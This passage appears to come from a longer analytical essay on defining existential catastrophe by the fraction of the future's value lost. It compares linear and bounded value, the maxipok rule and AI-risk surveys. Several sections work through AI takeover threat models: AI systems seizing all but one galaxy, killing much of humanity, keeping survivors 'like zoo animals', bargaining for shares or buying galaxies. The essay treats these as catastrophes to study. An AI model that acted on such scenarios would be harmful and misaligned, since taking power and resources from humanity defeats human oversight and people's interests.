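If humanity loses 10% of the galaxies and *q* stays at 1, *L* is 10%. But if the same event left a suspicious, militarised civilisation that got half as much value from each galaxy, *L* would be 55%. If it frightened people into using the remaining galaxies 11% better, the gain would cancel the loss. If people kept every galaxy but *q* fell to 0.1, *L* would be 90%.

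### Three losses under three kinds of value

The main alternative to linear value is bounded value, the view that value approaches a ceiling, so that further resources eventually add almost nothing. A logarithmic function falls between the two. Each doubling of the number of galaxies adds about the same amount of value, so the first thousand galaxies matter far more than the last thousand. With *N* at 20 billion, we can write it as

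value = ln(1 + *k*) / ln(1 + *N*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The value is 0 if humanity has no galaxies and 1 if it has all of them.

Suppose value is bounded, and one galaxy gets humanity halfway to the maximum. If each further galaxy closes half of the remaining gap, humanity can achieve over 99% of the maximum with seven galaxies.

| Galaxies lost | Loss if value is linear | Loss if value is logarithmic | Loss if a few galaxies reach the ceiling |
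|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.000000005% | 0.0000000002% | practically none |
| 10% (2 billion) | 10% | 0.4% | practically none |
| All but one | 99.999999995% | 97% | 50% |

Losing one galaxy is negligible in every column, so Bensinger's first example doesn't depend on linear value, but his second, losing two billion galaxies, does. If value is logarithmic, that loss removes 0.4% of the future's value, the same figure he used for a loss plainly too small to group with a loss of 40%. Humanity would then have to lose about 91% of the galaxies to lose 10% of the value.

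The bottom row is less stable because a logarithmic function depends on the unit we count in, and we have no ethical reason to count in galaxies. If we count stars instead, with 10²² in reach and 250 billion in the Milky Way, keeping only the Milky Way would preserve about 52% of the value instead of 3%. Losing 10% of the resources would reduce the value by 0.2% instead of 0.4%. Logarithmic value therefore implies that losing a tenth of the galaxies is a small loss, but we can say little about the value of keeping only one galaxy without specifying where the curve begins to flatten.

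### Choosing between the columns

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) define amounts of value by which gambles it would be right to take. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the better one and extinction is preferable to getting the worse one for certain.

To apply this to the table, suppose humanity is sure of 18 billion galaxies and could get the other two billion by accepting some risk of extinction. Someone who values galaxies linearly should accept any risk below 10%. With logarithmic value the limit is 0.4%, and with a low ceiling on value almost no risk is worth taking. Probably few voters would accept a 9% chance of extinction to get 20 billion galaxies instead of 18 billion.

 

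That reluctance might come from a dislike of risk rather than a belief that the last two billion galaxies are worth less. The definition doesn't separate the two, because it counts any justified caution about the gamble as a lower value for the extra galaxies.

The simplest argument for linear value is that a good life is worth as much in the last galaxy as in the first. Good lives elsewhere don't make the people there any worse off. If value grows more slowly than the number of equally good lives, some of those lives must add less than others, and it is hard to say which. On the total view in population ethics, value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so it is linear in the number of equally well-used galaxies. Value isn't linear on variable-value views, which combine total and average wellbeing, because adding lives of the same quality leaves the average unchanged.

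The best argument against the view that value is linear in resources comes from extreme gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live in the solar system, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. On the linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guarantee of this utopia. Someone who finds that absurd has a reason to think value has an upper limit.

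### Why a ceiling is hard to defend

Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most views that put a ceiling on value don't avoid the problem. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity probably controls only a tiny part of that value, because the universe may be vastly larger than the part we can see and may contain very many alien civilisations. Any smooth curve is almost a straight line over a small enough stretch, so the value that humanity adds would be nearly linear in its resources.

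If value is the logarithm of the total number of galaxies put to good use, and no one else is using any, losing 10% of our galaxies removes 0.4% of the value of humanity's survival. If aliens beyond our reach make good use of 100 times as many galaxies as we could ever have, the same loss removes just under 10%. Subtracting the value of the aliens' lives, as the loss fraction does, doesn't undo this effect, because their existence still puts our contribution on a flatter and straighter part of the curve.

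To keep a low ceiling on value, we have to apply it only to the difference that humanity makes. This fits how many people think about the future, since a person can want humanity to flourish without ranking whole universes. But such a view can, oddly, favour one option over another that is at least as likely to reach any given level of total goodness and more likely to reach some levels.

How the view combines good and bad things also matters. One method limits the total good and the total bad separately. If a single star system of happy people is enough to reach half the limit on good, a single star system of misery is enough to reach half the limit on bad. With 10²² stars within reach, a civilisation that used one part in 10²² of its resources for suffering would lose at least half of the achievable value. On this view, humanity could give up billions of galaxies and lose almost no value,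 but only if practically nothing bad ever happened in them.

The other method subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. This allows a good future to contain some suffering, but it also means that a tiny addition can greatly change a future's value. If a million galaxies of happiness and a million galaxies of misery cancel out, the future is no better than extinction, but adding a common-sense utopia around a single star makes it one of the best possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this implausible, and conclude that on most plausible views only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the available value.

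Their case for linear value is strongest against the view that the value of the universe has a ceiling. Against the view that only humanity's own contribution has a ceiling, they argue that it has several awkward implications, but linear value also has one in the extreme gamble. They also consider only views that can rank every pair of prospects and assign numbers to them, which excludes how many people think about morality. Their arguments favor linear value, but not strongly enough to treat the 10% figure as settled.

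### Acting without knowing which view is right

Someone who gives equal credence to linear value and to a low ceiling might average the two columns. Losing 10% of the galaxies would then reduce the future's value by 5%, and losing all but one would reduce it by 75%.

Moorhouse and MacAskill object to this kind of averaging because it assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on both views. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than previously thought. Under that assumption, the discovery should have reduced the linear view's weight in ordinary decisions to less than a billionth of what it was. It seems absurd that the linear view should become irrelevant because we learned that, on that view, more is at stake. On the methods they find more plausible, the linear view has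 more influence than its probability alone would give it. If it had nine times the influence of the bounded view, a 10% loss of galaxies would count as a 9% loss of value.

In 2014 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about ethics and decision theory, suggested a reason for the opposite conclusion. People once thought that the universe might support unlimited computation, but the best guess now is a finite amount, on the order of 10¹²⁰ operations. Dai imagined two people making a deal before they knew which was true. Tom, a utilitarian, cares enormously about the unlimited case, and Eve cares mainly about herself. They both expect to gain by agreeing that Tom will give Eve his million dollars if the amount is finite, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it is unlimited.

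Dai then applied this to a single person who is unsure about ethics. Bostrom and Ord had proposed that such a person imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. Delegates for theories that value resources linearly would have traded away their votes in small universes for votes in enormous ones. Our universe is small by comparison, so those delegates would now have little influence, and the person should care little about wasted galaxies.

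Dai still seemed to care about astronomical waste, and phrased the conclusion as a question. The later essay *Beyond Astronomical Waste* accepts that a utilitarian may reject the argument, and looks for sources of value much larger than our universe. An obvious objection is that nobody made the deal. But Dai pointed out that a person who refuses such trades may choose an option that none of their moral theories prefers. Even if the argument works, it only changes how much influence linear value should have on our decisions. On the linear view, losing 10% of the galaxies would still mean losing 10% of the value.

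### Humanity left with one galaxy

Linear and bounded views of value differ most about a future in which AI systems take everything except one galaxy. The Milky Way has 250 billion stars, or about 30 for each person alive today, which is enough to make everyone far richer than anyone is now. But Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that, if value is linear, the best feasible future would be 20 billion times as valuable as one in which a perfect society is confined to our galaxy and nobody puts the others to very good use.

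In an early version of this case, humanity keeps much less. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, argued against building AI whose friendliness depends on how people treat it. Such an AI has practical reasons to cooperate while humans are roughly its equals, but not once it is far more powerful. It might then "pension us off", giving humanity 1% of the galaxy in return for having been its parents and taking the rest. He called this "actually a decent payoff but still below the optimum", and worried that it might come with other restrictions that destroyed part of humanity's potential.

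One percent of the Milky Way is 2.5 billion stars, or one part in two trillion of the reachable universe. If the pension were instead 1% of all reachable galaxies, humanity would have 200 million of them. It would lose 99% of the possible value if value is linear in the number of galaxies, but only 19% if value is logarithmic. Yudkowsky's later standard for an okay outcome, 20% of the maximum value, would require four billion galaxies if value is linear and about 114 if it is logarithmic.

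Bostrom gives a more attractive version in *Superintelligence* (2014). He asks what would happen if an AI tried to create as much pleasure as possible. It might fill the universe with "hedonium", his term in *Science AMA series* for matter arranged in the best way to generate pleasurable experience. Human brains are not the most efficient arrangement, so we would probably all die. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the AI converts almost everything but leaves us a preserve, such as the Milky Way. By his count, that would still leave a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure.

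The compromise works because the two sides value galaxies differently. The AI's goal is linear, so it loses almost nothing by giving up one galaxy in 20 billion. People who mainly want good lives for themselves and their families can get nearly everything they want from that one galaxy. But whether the outcome is good overall depends on what makes a life go well. If pleasure is all that matters, the division loses about one part in 20 billion of the future's value. If a good life also requires knowledge, friendship and freedom, and value is linear, the same division could lose almost all of it.

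### Whether an AI would leave us anything

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that AI systems that had taken over could keep people alive while giving up very little, mainly through a delay to their industrial expansion. Moving everyone into shelters would probably delay it by less than a month, and even leaving the Earth intact would probably delay it by less than a year. At Ord's rate, a year's delay loses one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies. Giving humans a whole star later on would use up an even smaller share of resources.

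An AI might therefore spare people if it cared about them very slightly, or if it expected some other civilisation to reward it for doing so. Greenblatt thought it about 70% likely that a small motivation of this kind would exist and be enough to stop the expansion from killing most people. He was less hopeful about the takeover itself, since an AI might kill many people to win or to secure its position, and a slight preference wouldn't prevent that. Overall, he estimated that a takeover would kill about half the people alive at the time in expectation, with a 25% chance of extinction.

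A critic in the same discussion questioned whether caring slightly about something means spending a small share of one's resources on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that cared a little about the Earth might care more about whatever it could make from one extra galaxy. Greenblatt replied that by caring slightly he meant being willing to give up a tiny fraction of one's resources, however rich one becomes. He said that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

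They disagreed about whether the AI's own values would be linear. An AI that wants as much as possible of one thing has no reason to leave humanity a galaxy, or even a planet, unless it gets something in return. If its desires level off, or if it respects the wishes of those already alive, leaving humanity a galaxy would be a trivial sacrifice. Greenblatt's 70% therefore depends on a guess about the goals of systems that don't yet exist, and human behaviour is limited evidence about those goals.

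Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that he doubted people would survive in any form they would welcome. He thought an AI's weak preferences about humans would probably be distorted, and that letting existing people live as they choose probably wouldn't be the best way to satisfy them. He was also sceptical that aliens would trade for our survival. But he thought he and Greenblatt agreed on the main point, that such an AI would permanently ruin the future and at best keep humans as something like zoo animals. Greenblatt had also written that a takeover without extinction would still leave people without power and probably make the future much less good.

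If value is linear in resources, the disagreement about survival has almost no effect on the loss fraction, because extinction loses 100% of the future's value and being left with one galaxy loses 99.999999995%. With the low ceiling in the table, the losses are 100% and 50%, so surviving with one galaxy preserves half of the future's value. For people alive today, who could not use a second galaxy, survival may matter more than anything else in the comparison.

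Even if value has a ceiling low enough to make keeping one galaxy acceptable, the outcome also depends on the conditions under which humanity keeps it. Common-sense utopia is good partly because people there are free. People kept like zoo animals in a galaxy of 250 billion stars would achieve less value than free people with the same galaxy, wherever the ceiling lies.

### Keeping every galaxy and using them badly

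Humanity could also keep all 20 billion galaxies and still lose most of the future's value. Counting galaxies would reveal no loss at all.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give many ways in which people could keep control of resources but lose much of their potential value. People might treat digital minds as property, leaving vast numbers of them with much worse lives than they could have had. They might fill the galaxies with blissful machines when a good life also requires autonomy and growth. Or they might do the opposite and use enormous amounts of resources to support rich human lives when only pleasure matters. If a human life needed a thousand times as much matter as a machine with the same amount of pleasure, that mistake would waste 99.9% of the resources.

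The people making these mistakes might be content. Most societies since the invention of farming have practised slavery, the subjugation of women or other serious wrongs, often without seeing them as wrong. Today farming makes tens of billions of animals miserable every year. This is good evidence that prosperous societies can overlook large moral failures, but weaker evidence that they will do so for ever, since most of the world eventually turned against slavery.

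In a simple model, moderate failures can combine into a large loss of value. Suppose the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 3% of the maximum. A future with four perfect factors and one at 0.1 loses 90% of its value. A future with all five factors at 0.9 still loses 41%, about four times as much as losing a tenth of the galaxies. These results depend on multiplying the factors. If we averaged them instead, a future with all five at 0.9 would lose only 10%.

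Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect the best uses of resources to be far better than typical ones. They mention a preliminary survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Memory is an unreliable measure of intensity, and human experiences may be a poor guide to what other minds could feel. But if the best use of a galaxy were even ten times as good as the typical one, using every galaxy in the typical way would lose as much value as giving up 18 billion galaxies.

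Even if people agreed on what was good, they could spend whole galaxies on things they consider less important unless they also agreed to fund it together. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming, but that each person values less than their own private projects. Suppose a million people each value a unit of private spending at 1, and a unit spent by anyone on a shared moral goal at 0.001. Acting alone, each spends everything privately. If they all agreed to fund the shared goal, each would get 1,000 in value for every unit of private spending they gave up.

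Bad use of resources is not inevitable, even if only a narrow range of futures contains most of the value. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because people set out to build them. Similarly, people might get most of the value if they tried to find out what was valuable and could bargain with one another.

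Whether bad use counts as a loss depends on the baseline. If people would probably have used the galaxies badly anyway, the future falls short of the best possible one without losing any expected value. A loss is easier to identify when a particular decision makes the bad use permanent. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the first division of space could be such a decision, because the early settlers would claim nearly all the resources that will ever be available. Rules that gave everything to whoever arrived first could leave those resources with very few owners. An equal division with little scope for trade could leave many of the resources with people who had no good use for them.

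Giving up some galaxies could even make the future better. Suppose people were about to settle every galaxy under rules that would achieve only 50% of the possible value of each. An agreement might give a tenth of the galaxies, or two billion, to AI systems that would do nothing of value with them, but raise the figure to 60% in the rest. If value is linear in the number of galaxies, the total would rise from 50% to 54% of what was possible, an 8% improvement.

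## How the threshold changes the probability

The probability of existential catastrophe is P(*L* > *t*), the probability that the loss fraction *L* is above the threshold *t*. A forecaster who assigns a probability to each possible loss, from almost nothing to the whole future, can calculate this probability for any threshold.

Raising the threshold can only lower this probability or leave it the same, because every future that loses more than 50% of the reachable universe also loses more than 10%. A future that loses 30% exceeds the 10% threshold but not the 50% one.

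The area under the curve is the expected loss. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to losing 60% of the future. That possibility adds 20 percentage points to the curve at every threshold below 60% and nothing above it. It therefore adds a strip 0.2 high and 0.6 wide, with an area of 0.12, and it also adds 12% (20% of 60%) to the expected loss. The same is true of every other possible loss, so the strips add up to the expected loss:

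expected loss = ∫ P(*L* > *t*) d*t*, taken from *t* = 0 to *t* = 1

This works only if *L* always lies between 0 and 1. Futures worse than extinction have an *L* above 1, so part of their strip extends past the right edge of the graph. A 1% chance of a future so full of suffering that *L* is 20 would add 20 percentage points to the expected loss, but only one to the probability of existential catastrophe. To keep *L* from falling below 0, we have to measure losses against a future at least as good as any possible outcome, such as one in which AI goes as well as it could.

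### Two forecasters who expect the same loss

Two hypothetical forecasters, A and B, both forecast an expected loss of about 30% of the future. A gives a 30% chance of losing 99% and a 70% chance of losing 0.5%. B gives a 10% chance of losing 95%, a 20% chance of losing 60%, a 40% chance of losing 20%, and a 30% chance of losing 2%.

| Threshold | A's probability of existential catastrophe | B's probability |
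|---|---|---|
| One galaxy | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 30% | 100% |
| 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 90% | 30% | 10% |

At a threshold of 50%, they seem to agree completely. At 10%, B seems more than twice as worried as A, and at 90%, A seems three times as worried as B. We can't see how they differ at a threshold of one galaxy, because both say 100%. Even A's smallest loss is equivalent to 100 million of the 20 billion reachable galaxies.

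Other forecasters with an expected loss of 30% could differ even more. Their probability of losing more than 10% of the future could be anything from 22% to 100%. For losses above 50% the range is 0% to 60%, and for losses above 90% it is 0% to 33%. A forecaster would reach the 60% figure by giving a 60% chance to losing just over half the future and otherwise expecting no loss.

Inferring the expected loss from a probability is just as uncertain. If we know only that someone gives a 30% chance to losing more than half the future, their expected loss could be anywhere from 15% to 65%. If they also give a 30% chance to losing more than 10% and a 30% chance to losing more than 90%, it must be between 27% and 37%. Asking for probabilities at a low threshold and a high one therefore reveals much more than asking for one in the middle.

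### Why AI might take everything or nothing

Bensinger thinks most AI catastrophes would destroy over 98% of the future's value, which is close to A's view. One person who tried to predict the results of his survey also decided that it hardly mattered whether "drastically less" meant 5% less or 90% less.

The argument for this view is that an AI system could win control only if it were strong enough to stop people from switching it off or fighting back, and a system that strong could probably take the remaining resources as well. If its goals are linear in resources, the last galaxy is worth as much to it as the first. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, launching probes to 762 million galaxies takes about six hours, so leaving half of them to humanity would save the AI only three hours and might create a rival. But if a takeover attempt failed early, people might repair the damage and lose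 very little.

The shape of this distribution wouldn't change if the AI were slightly kind and left people the Earth or even the Milky Way. If value is linear in resources, the AI would have to leave humanity two billion galaxies to bring the loss down to 90%. To do that, it would have to care substantially about people or have a reason to bargain with them.

Bensinger's argument is about AI systems that take over completely. It doesn't cover AI that leaves people in charge but gives them poor advice, or that helps one group lock in its values permanently. Such losses could be any size, so someone might agree with Bensinger about takeovers and still have a distribution like B's for AI as a whole.

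### How humanity could lose only part of the universe

A bargain could turn an all-or-nothing gamble into a partial loss. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of taking everything if it tries, and gets nothing if it fails. If it values galaxies linearly, it should prefer a guaranteed share of more than 30% of them to trying. People who especially want to avoid losing everything might offer it slightly more than 30%, which would benefit both sides.

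The bargain raises humanity's expected loss only slightly above the original 30%. But the probability of losing more than half the future falls from 30% to zero, while the probability of losing more than a tenth rises from 30% to 100%. Someone with a threshold of 50% would therefore say that the bargain had removed all the risk of existential catastrophe, while someone with a threshold of 10% would say that it had made a catastrophe certain.

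Such a bargain would be hard to enforce. An AI with a 30% chance of winning this year might have a 90% chance in ten years, and would then have little reason to keep the agreement unless it valued promise-keeping for its own sake. People might also break the agreement once they had learned to control the AI. Bargains seem most likely to last if neither side can become much stronger than the other before they divide the galaxies.

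Several AI systems might also divide the universe among themselves because none could defeat the others. If five equally strong systems did this and only one used its share in ways people would value, the loss would be 80%. That would be an existential catastrophe at a threshold of 50% but not at 90%. *Beyond Existential Risk* says that groups with different values could divide space roughly in proportion to their power when settlement began. Individuals within each group might then divide their own share between good and bad uses, so the total could be almost anywhere from 0% to 100% of the best possible value.

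AI systems could even buy galaxies. One informal estimate puts the market price of an average galaxy at between $250 and $25,000, invested today. The upper figure is the world's total assets, about $500 trillion, divided by 20 billion galaxies. At that price, a person with average wealth, about $60,000, could afford two or three. If galaxies sold for much less than $250, a later government would probably call the sale unfair and reverse it.

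Suppose AI systems own 1% of all wealth at first, their wealth grows 10% a year faster than everyone else's, and galaxies are sold to buyers in proportion to their wealth. The AI systems would get 10% of the galaxies in a sale held after 25 years, half after 48 years, and 90% after 71. If the AI systems used their galaxies for nothing of value, delaying the sale by less than half a century would raise the loss from Bensinger's threshold to Aird's, without any fighting.

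This calculation assumes that property rights survive the arrival of machines far more capable than people, which critics of the estimate doubted. Today's capital earns a return largely because production needs it, and advanced technology may end that need. Owners also have to manage or defend what they own, and people who couldn't do either would depend on the goodwill of those who could. Private ownership could lead to a partial loss peacefully, but it isn't a strong reason to expect one.

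### Whether a division of galaxies would last

If the strongest party could later conquer the others, dividing the reachable universe would only postpone an all-or-nothing outcome. Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, argues that conquest between galaxies would rarely be worthwhile. He imagines a war between two civilisations of about equal strength, one controlling the Milky Way and the other Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. Both have reached the limits of technology, but neither can travel faster than light.

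The attacker's most powerful weapon would be a laser that combined the output of many stars. With the 10³⁵ watts that Millidge assumes, it could deliver enough energy to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. (He says ten microseconds, but his figures give the longer time.) The target would have no warning, because no light from the attacker could arrive before the beam did. But the attacker would see its targets as they were 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to reach them. It could hit stars and planets, which move predictably, but not settlements that changed course at random.

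Projectiles could steer towards moving targets, but at 90% of the speed of light they would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from their launch, and defenders would only have to push them slightly off course. Invasion ships would be even easier to stop, because they would have to brake for thousands of years with their exhaust pointing at the defenders. They would then face defenders with a whole galaxy's industry close at hand. Millidge concludes that an attacker would use more resources than it could gain, so even an AI that wanted only paperclips would make more of them by staying in its own galaxy.

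Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who popularised the argument, infers that the universe will become a "stable patchwork" in which whoever settles a galaxy first probably keeps it. He expects the race to settle galaxies to last a few million years. That may be true of the nearest galaxies, but ships would need billions of years to reach most of the others.

The argument is speculative, as Millidge says. He ignores espionage and persuasion, and one reader objected that he gives far-future civilisations weapons people can already imagine. An attacker that hated its neighbour might also attack even if it lost more than it gained. In a separate discussion of future competition, one commenter estimated about an 80% chance that defence would have the advantage, and put the expected loss from leaving purely expansionist rivals alone at around 20%. This is again a gamble between losing everything and losing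 nothing.

Peace could also lower the value of the galaxies humanity keeps. According to Millidge, defenders are safe only if they scatter their people and machines widely and keep them moving, which wastes energy and slows communication. If humanity kept half the galaxies but these precautions reduced the value of each by a tenth, it would lose 55% of the future's value instead of 50%.

Millidge argues that defence has a much smaller advantage within a galaxy than between galaxies, because defenders get less warning and attackers can aim better. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests, more optimistically, that even a single star system could hold out against a much stronger attacker by using dust clouds and threatening to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If Millidge is right, humans would be safer with a galaxy of their own than with 1% of the Milky Way. Intergalactic distance would not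 protect them on Earth, where a takeover would presumably begin.

Strong defences make any division last, even an unequal one. Human and AI ships would set out from the same place, so the faster ones would reach every galaxy first. On the way to Andromeda, a ship travelling at 99% of the speed of light would overtake one travelling at 98% that had left 25,000 years earlier. Without an agreement, or some way for each side to block the other's launches, the owner of the fastest ships could take everything, and strong defences would then make its monopoly permanent.

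A lead on the ground could have the same result. A participant in the discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* thought that a one-year head start in industrial expansion would be decisive, and that rival factions would therefore all start together. The effect of a year's lead depends on how fast industry can grow. If industry doubles every five years, as Armstrong and Sandberg in effect assume, the lead makes a faction only 15% larger than its rival. If it doubles every two weeks, which the participant considered possible with advanced robots, the lead makes the faction 67 million times as large. Faster growth therefore favours A's distribution over B's.

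### Maxipok and the choice of threshold

The shape of the distribution also determines whether maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, works well. For A, it works at any threshold between 1% and 90%, because only one outcome is worth worrying about and reducing its probability is the same as reducing the expected loss. For B, the choice that follows from the rule depends on the threshold. Suppose B can choose one of three projects, each of which halves the probability of one kind of loss, and that in the futures a project rescues, only 2% is lost.

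| Project | Fall in P(*L* > 90%) | Fall in P(*L* > 50%) | Fall in P(*L* > 10%) | Fall in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance of losing 95% | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points | 4.7 points |
| Halve the chance of losing 60% | 0 | 10 points | 10 points | 5.8 points |
| Halve the chance of losing 20% | 0 | 0 | 20 points | 3.6 points |

Under maxipok, B should work on the 95% loss if the threshold is 90%, the 60% loss if it is 50%, and the 20% loss if it is 10%. Only the 50% threshold leads B to the project that saves the most value, and it does so by coincidence, because of the particular numbers used.

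Bostrom acknowledged this limitation of the rule when he replied to Beckstead's case for caring about trajectory changes in general. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad, and that it would be less useful if many scenarios in between were about equally plausible.

### The case against two groups of futures

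MacAskill and Assadi, in *Against Maxipok*, and in the longer paper *Beyond Existential Risk*, deny that futures fall into two such groups. They first separate two ways in which an action can do good. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if we do avoid it. If catastrophe is worth nothing, and an action changes these from *P*₀ and *K*₀ to *P*₁ and *K*₁, it changes expected value by

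(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀)

The left term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the right term is the gain from improving the futures without a catastrophe. In the world government example, *P* rises from 0.99 to 1 while *K* falls from 100 to 95. Preventing extinction adds 1 and making the surviving future worse subtracts 5, for a total of −4, but only the gain of 1 counts under Maxipok.

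Ignoring the term on the right would do little harm if nothing could change *K* by much. That would follow from a claim called Dichotomy, that whatever we do, nearly all the probability lies in two clusters of futures, one worth almost nothing and the other very good. A's distribution has this form, unlike B's.

Bostrom expected two clusters because he thought many fairly good civilisations might "asymptote to the optimal track". A society that achieved 1% of the possible value might keep improving until it achieved 90%. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator, for example, might learn what was good and not care, or might even avoid moral arguments so as not to change his mind.

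Growing wealth might help, because people tire of luxuries and could spend the rest of their money on moral goals. But some private desires, such as the desire to own more than everyone else, have no limit. Some people's moral goals are also mistaken, and they could spend the money on endless temples. In the comments on *Against Maxipok*, one reader argued that people who want to do what is right, whatever it turns out to be, should come to agree as they share information. That seems plausible for people who are open to persuasion, but the dictator isn't.

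A low ceiling on value would also produce two clusters if almost every surviving civilisation came close to the ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi object that badness seems to have no matching limit. A solar system full of beings in agony would be about ten times as bad if it were ten times as large, even if a utopia ten times as large would not be ten times as good. Bad futures would then span an enormous range, with loss fractions far above 100%. A commenter thought that, unless someone created suffering as a threat, vast numbers of miserable lives were unlikely because people could choose to die. But a mind that someone else owned might not be able to make that choice.

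Dichotomy might also hold because the best use of resources is so much better than any other that only futures devoted to it are worth much. In the sense MacAskill and Assadi define, this requires typical good uses to be worth less than a thousandth of the best. To test this, they ask whether you would give up ten years as good as the best moments of your life for a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, with ten neutral years otherwise. Most people would probably refuse, which suggests that they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better. But nobody has had that experience, and MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided.

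MacAskill and Assadi have two more general objections. The first is that if groups with different values divide the galaxies, the value of the future depends on how much each group gets, even if one use of resources is a thousand times better than the rest. The second is that uncertainty tends to fill the gap between the clusters. Someone who thought A and B equally likely to be right would average their curves, giving 50% at a threshold of 10%, 30% at 50%, and 20% at 90%. Averaging could still leave two clusters if much more value were at stake in the cases where Dichotomy is true, but they find no good reason to think so.

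One reader replied that dividing the galaxies could make outcomes more alike. If each group is equally likely to use its share well or waste it, the loss with four equal groups could easily be 25% or 75%. With 10,000 equal groups acting independently, it would almost always be within about a percentage point of 50%. The reader concluded that, in that case, people should concentrate on avoiding extinction before the division, because the average would be hard to influence afterwards.

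The arithmetic is right, but groups that came from the same planet, and perhaps relied on similar AI advisers, would tend to make the same mistakes. Decisions made before the division could also affect all of them. If better education or fairer rules raised each group's chance of success from 50% to 55%, the expected loss would fall by five percentage points without making extinction any less likely. A cluster around 50% also makes the threshold especially important. With the 10,000 groups, the probability of existential catastrophe would be about 98% at a threshold of 49% and about 2% at a threshold of 51%.

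### Whether smaller changes can last

Maxipok could also be right if the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade, so that improving institutions or values now would do nothing for the distant future. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would justify the narrower rule of maximising the chance that a civilisation of human origin survives in some form. That rule would remove the usual case for making AI safe, because AI systems that killed everyone could carry on such a civilisation.

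They think this century is at least as likely to permanently fix some values, institutions or division of resources as it is to end in extinction. Apart from space settlement, the main way this could happen is through AI systems that enforce a constitution. Such systems could store copies of themselves in many places and check their current goals against the originals.

Commenters doubted that this would keep anything fixed forever. An AI that kept learning might come to understand its own goals differently, even if their wording never changed. Rational agents also sometimes act at random, and over billions of years a chance action might let a society escape. These objections weaken claims about permanence, but a temporary change can still matter. If value were spread evenly over time, an arrangement that lowered it by 10% and broke down halfway through the future would still remove 5% of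 the total.

### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Several commenters defended maxipok by making a weaker claim for it. One called it a "type error" to say that the rule is false, because a rule of thumb can only be more or less useful than the alternatives. To replace it, critics would have to show both that better actions exist and that people who went looking for them would do better than people who followed maxipok.

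The same commenter proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most of the things that could become fixed and keep us from the best futures would leave less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. This allows for exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a good civilisation and a worthless one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that something harmful becomes fixed, and that it removes more than 90% of the value in four cases out of five and half the value in the other. The probability of existential catastrophe is then 30% at a threshold of 10% and 24% at a threshold of 90%. The threshold makes some difference, but much less than it does for B.

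This weaker claim is easier to believe than strict Dichotomy, and it would make maxipok a reasonable guide to many decisions about AI takeover. The claim is less convincing for decisions about how people share power, where compromises are common and partial losses seem likely. MacAskill and Assadi would replace maxipok's single goal with a list of "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. A 0.1% risk of extinction would qualify, and so might a law on the rights of digital minds.

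Rivals would find it harder to agree on a list like that. Another commenter observed that the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do anything that would end the world, but would struggle to agree on which values to make permanent, or even on how to decide. Maxipok has this practical advantage only if the threshold is high. Almost any government would recognise a future that had lost 90% of its value as a disaster, but a change that one government considered a 10% loss could easily be an improvement in the view of another.

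## What surveys and published estimates show

Bensinger's May 2021 survey asked about two possible causes of a "drastically less" valuable future, and the average answers were about 30% and 40%. In a survey that Clarke, Carlier and Schuett published the following month, the average answer to what looks like a broader question was 23%. Neither survey stated how large the loss had to be, so respondents may have had different sizes of loss in mind as well as different views of how likely it was.

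### Bensinger's survey

For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021), Bensinger sent questions to about 117 people, and 44 (38%) replied. They included researchers at his own institute (MIRI), OpenAI, the funder Open Philanthropy, and research groups at Oxford and Berkeley.

One question was about a loss caused by "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". The mean answer was about 30% and the median 20%. The other was about a loss caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended, and the mean answer was about 40% and the median 30%. Individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%, and one person gave only ranges (10–50% and 10–90%).

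In his notes on the research question, Bensinger asked respondents to imagine a world like ours in which civilisation made an enormous research effort, such as ten thousand simulated researchers working for 200 years of their own time. He told them not to compare our future with one in which God handed us a perfect program. In the formula for the loss fraction, *A* is therefore a future that better preparation could have produced, which is a lower standard than the best possible future. The other question had no such note, and a respondent who answered 80% asked which two worlds to compare.

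Several respondents said their answers depended on how they read the questions. One answered 20% to both as a compromise between two readings of "drastically less", and would have given a higher figure if the phrase had meant only a great future that could have been far better.

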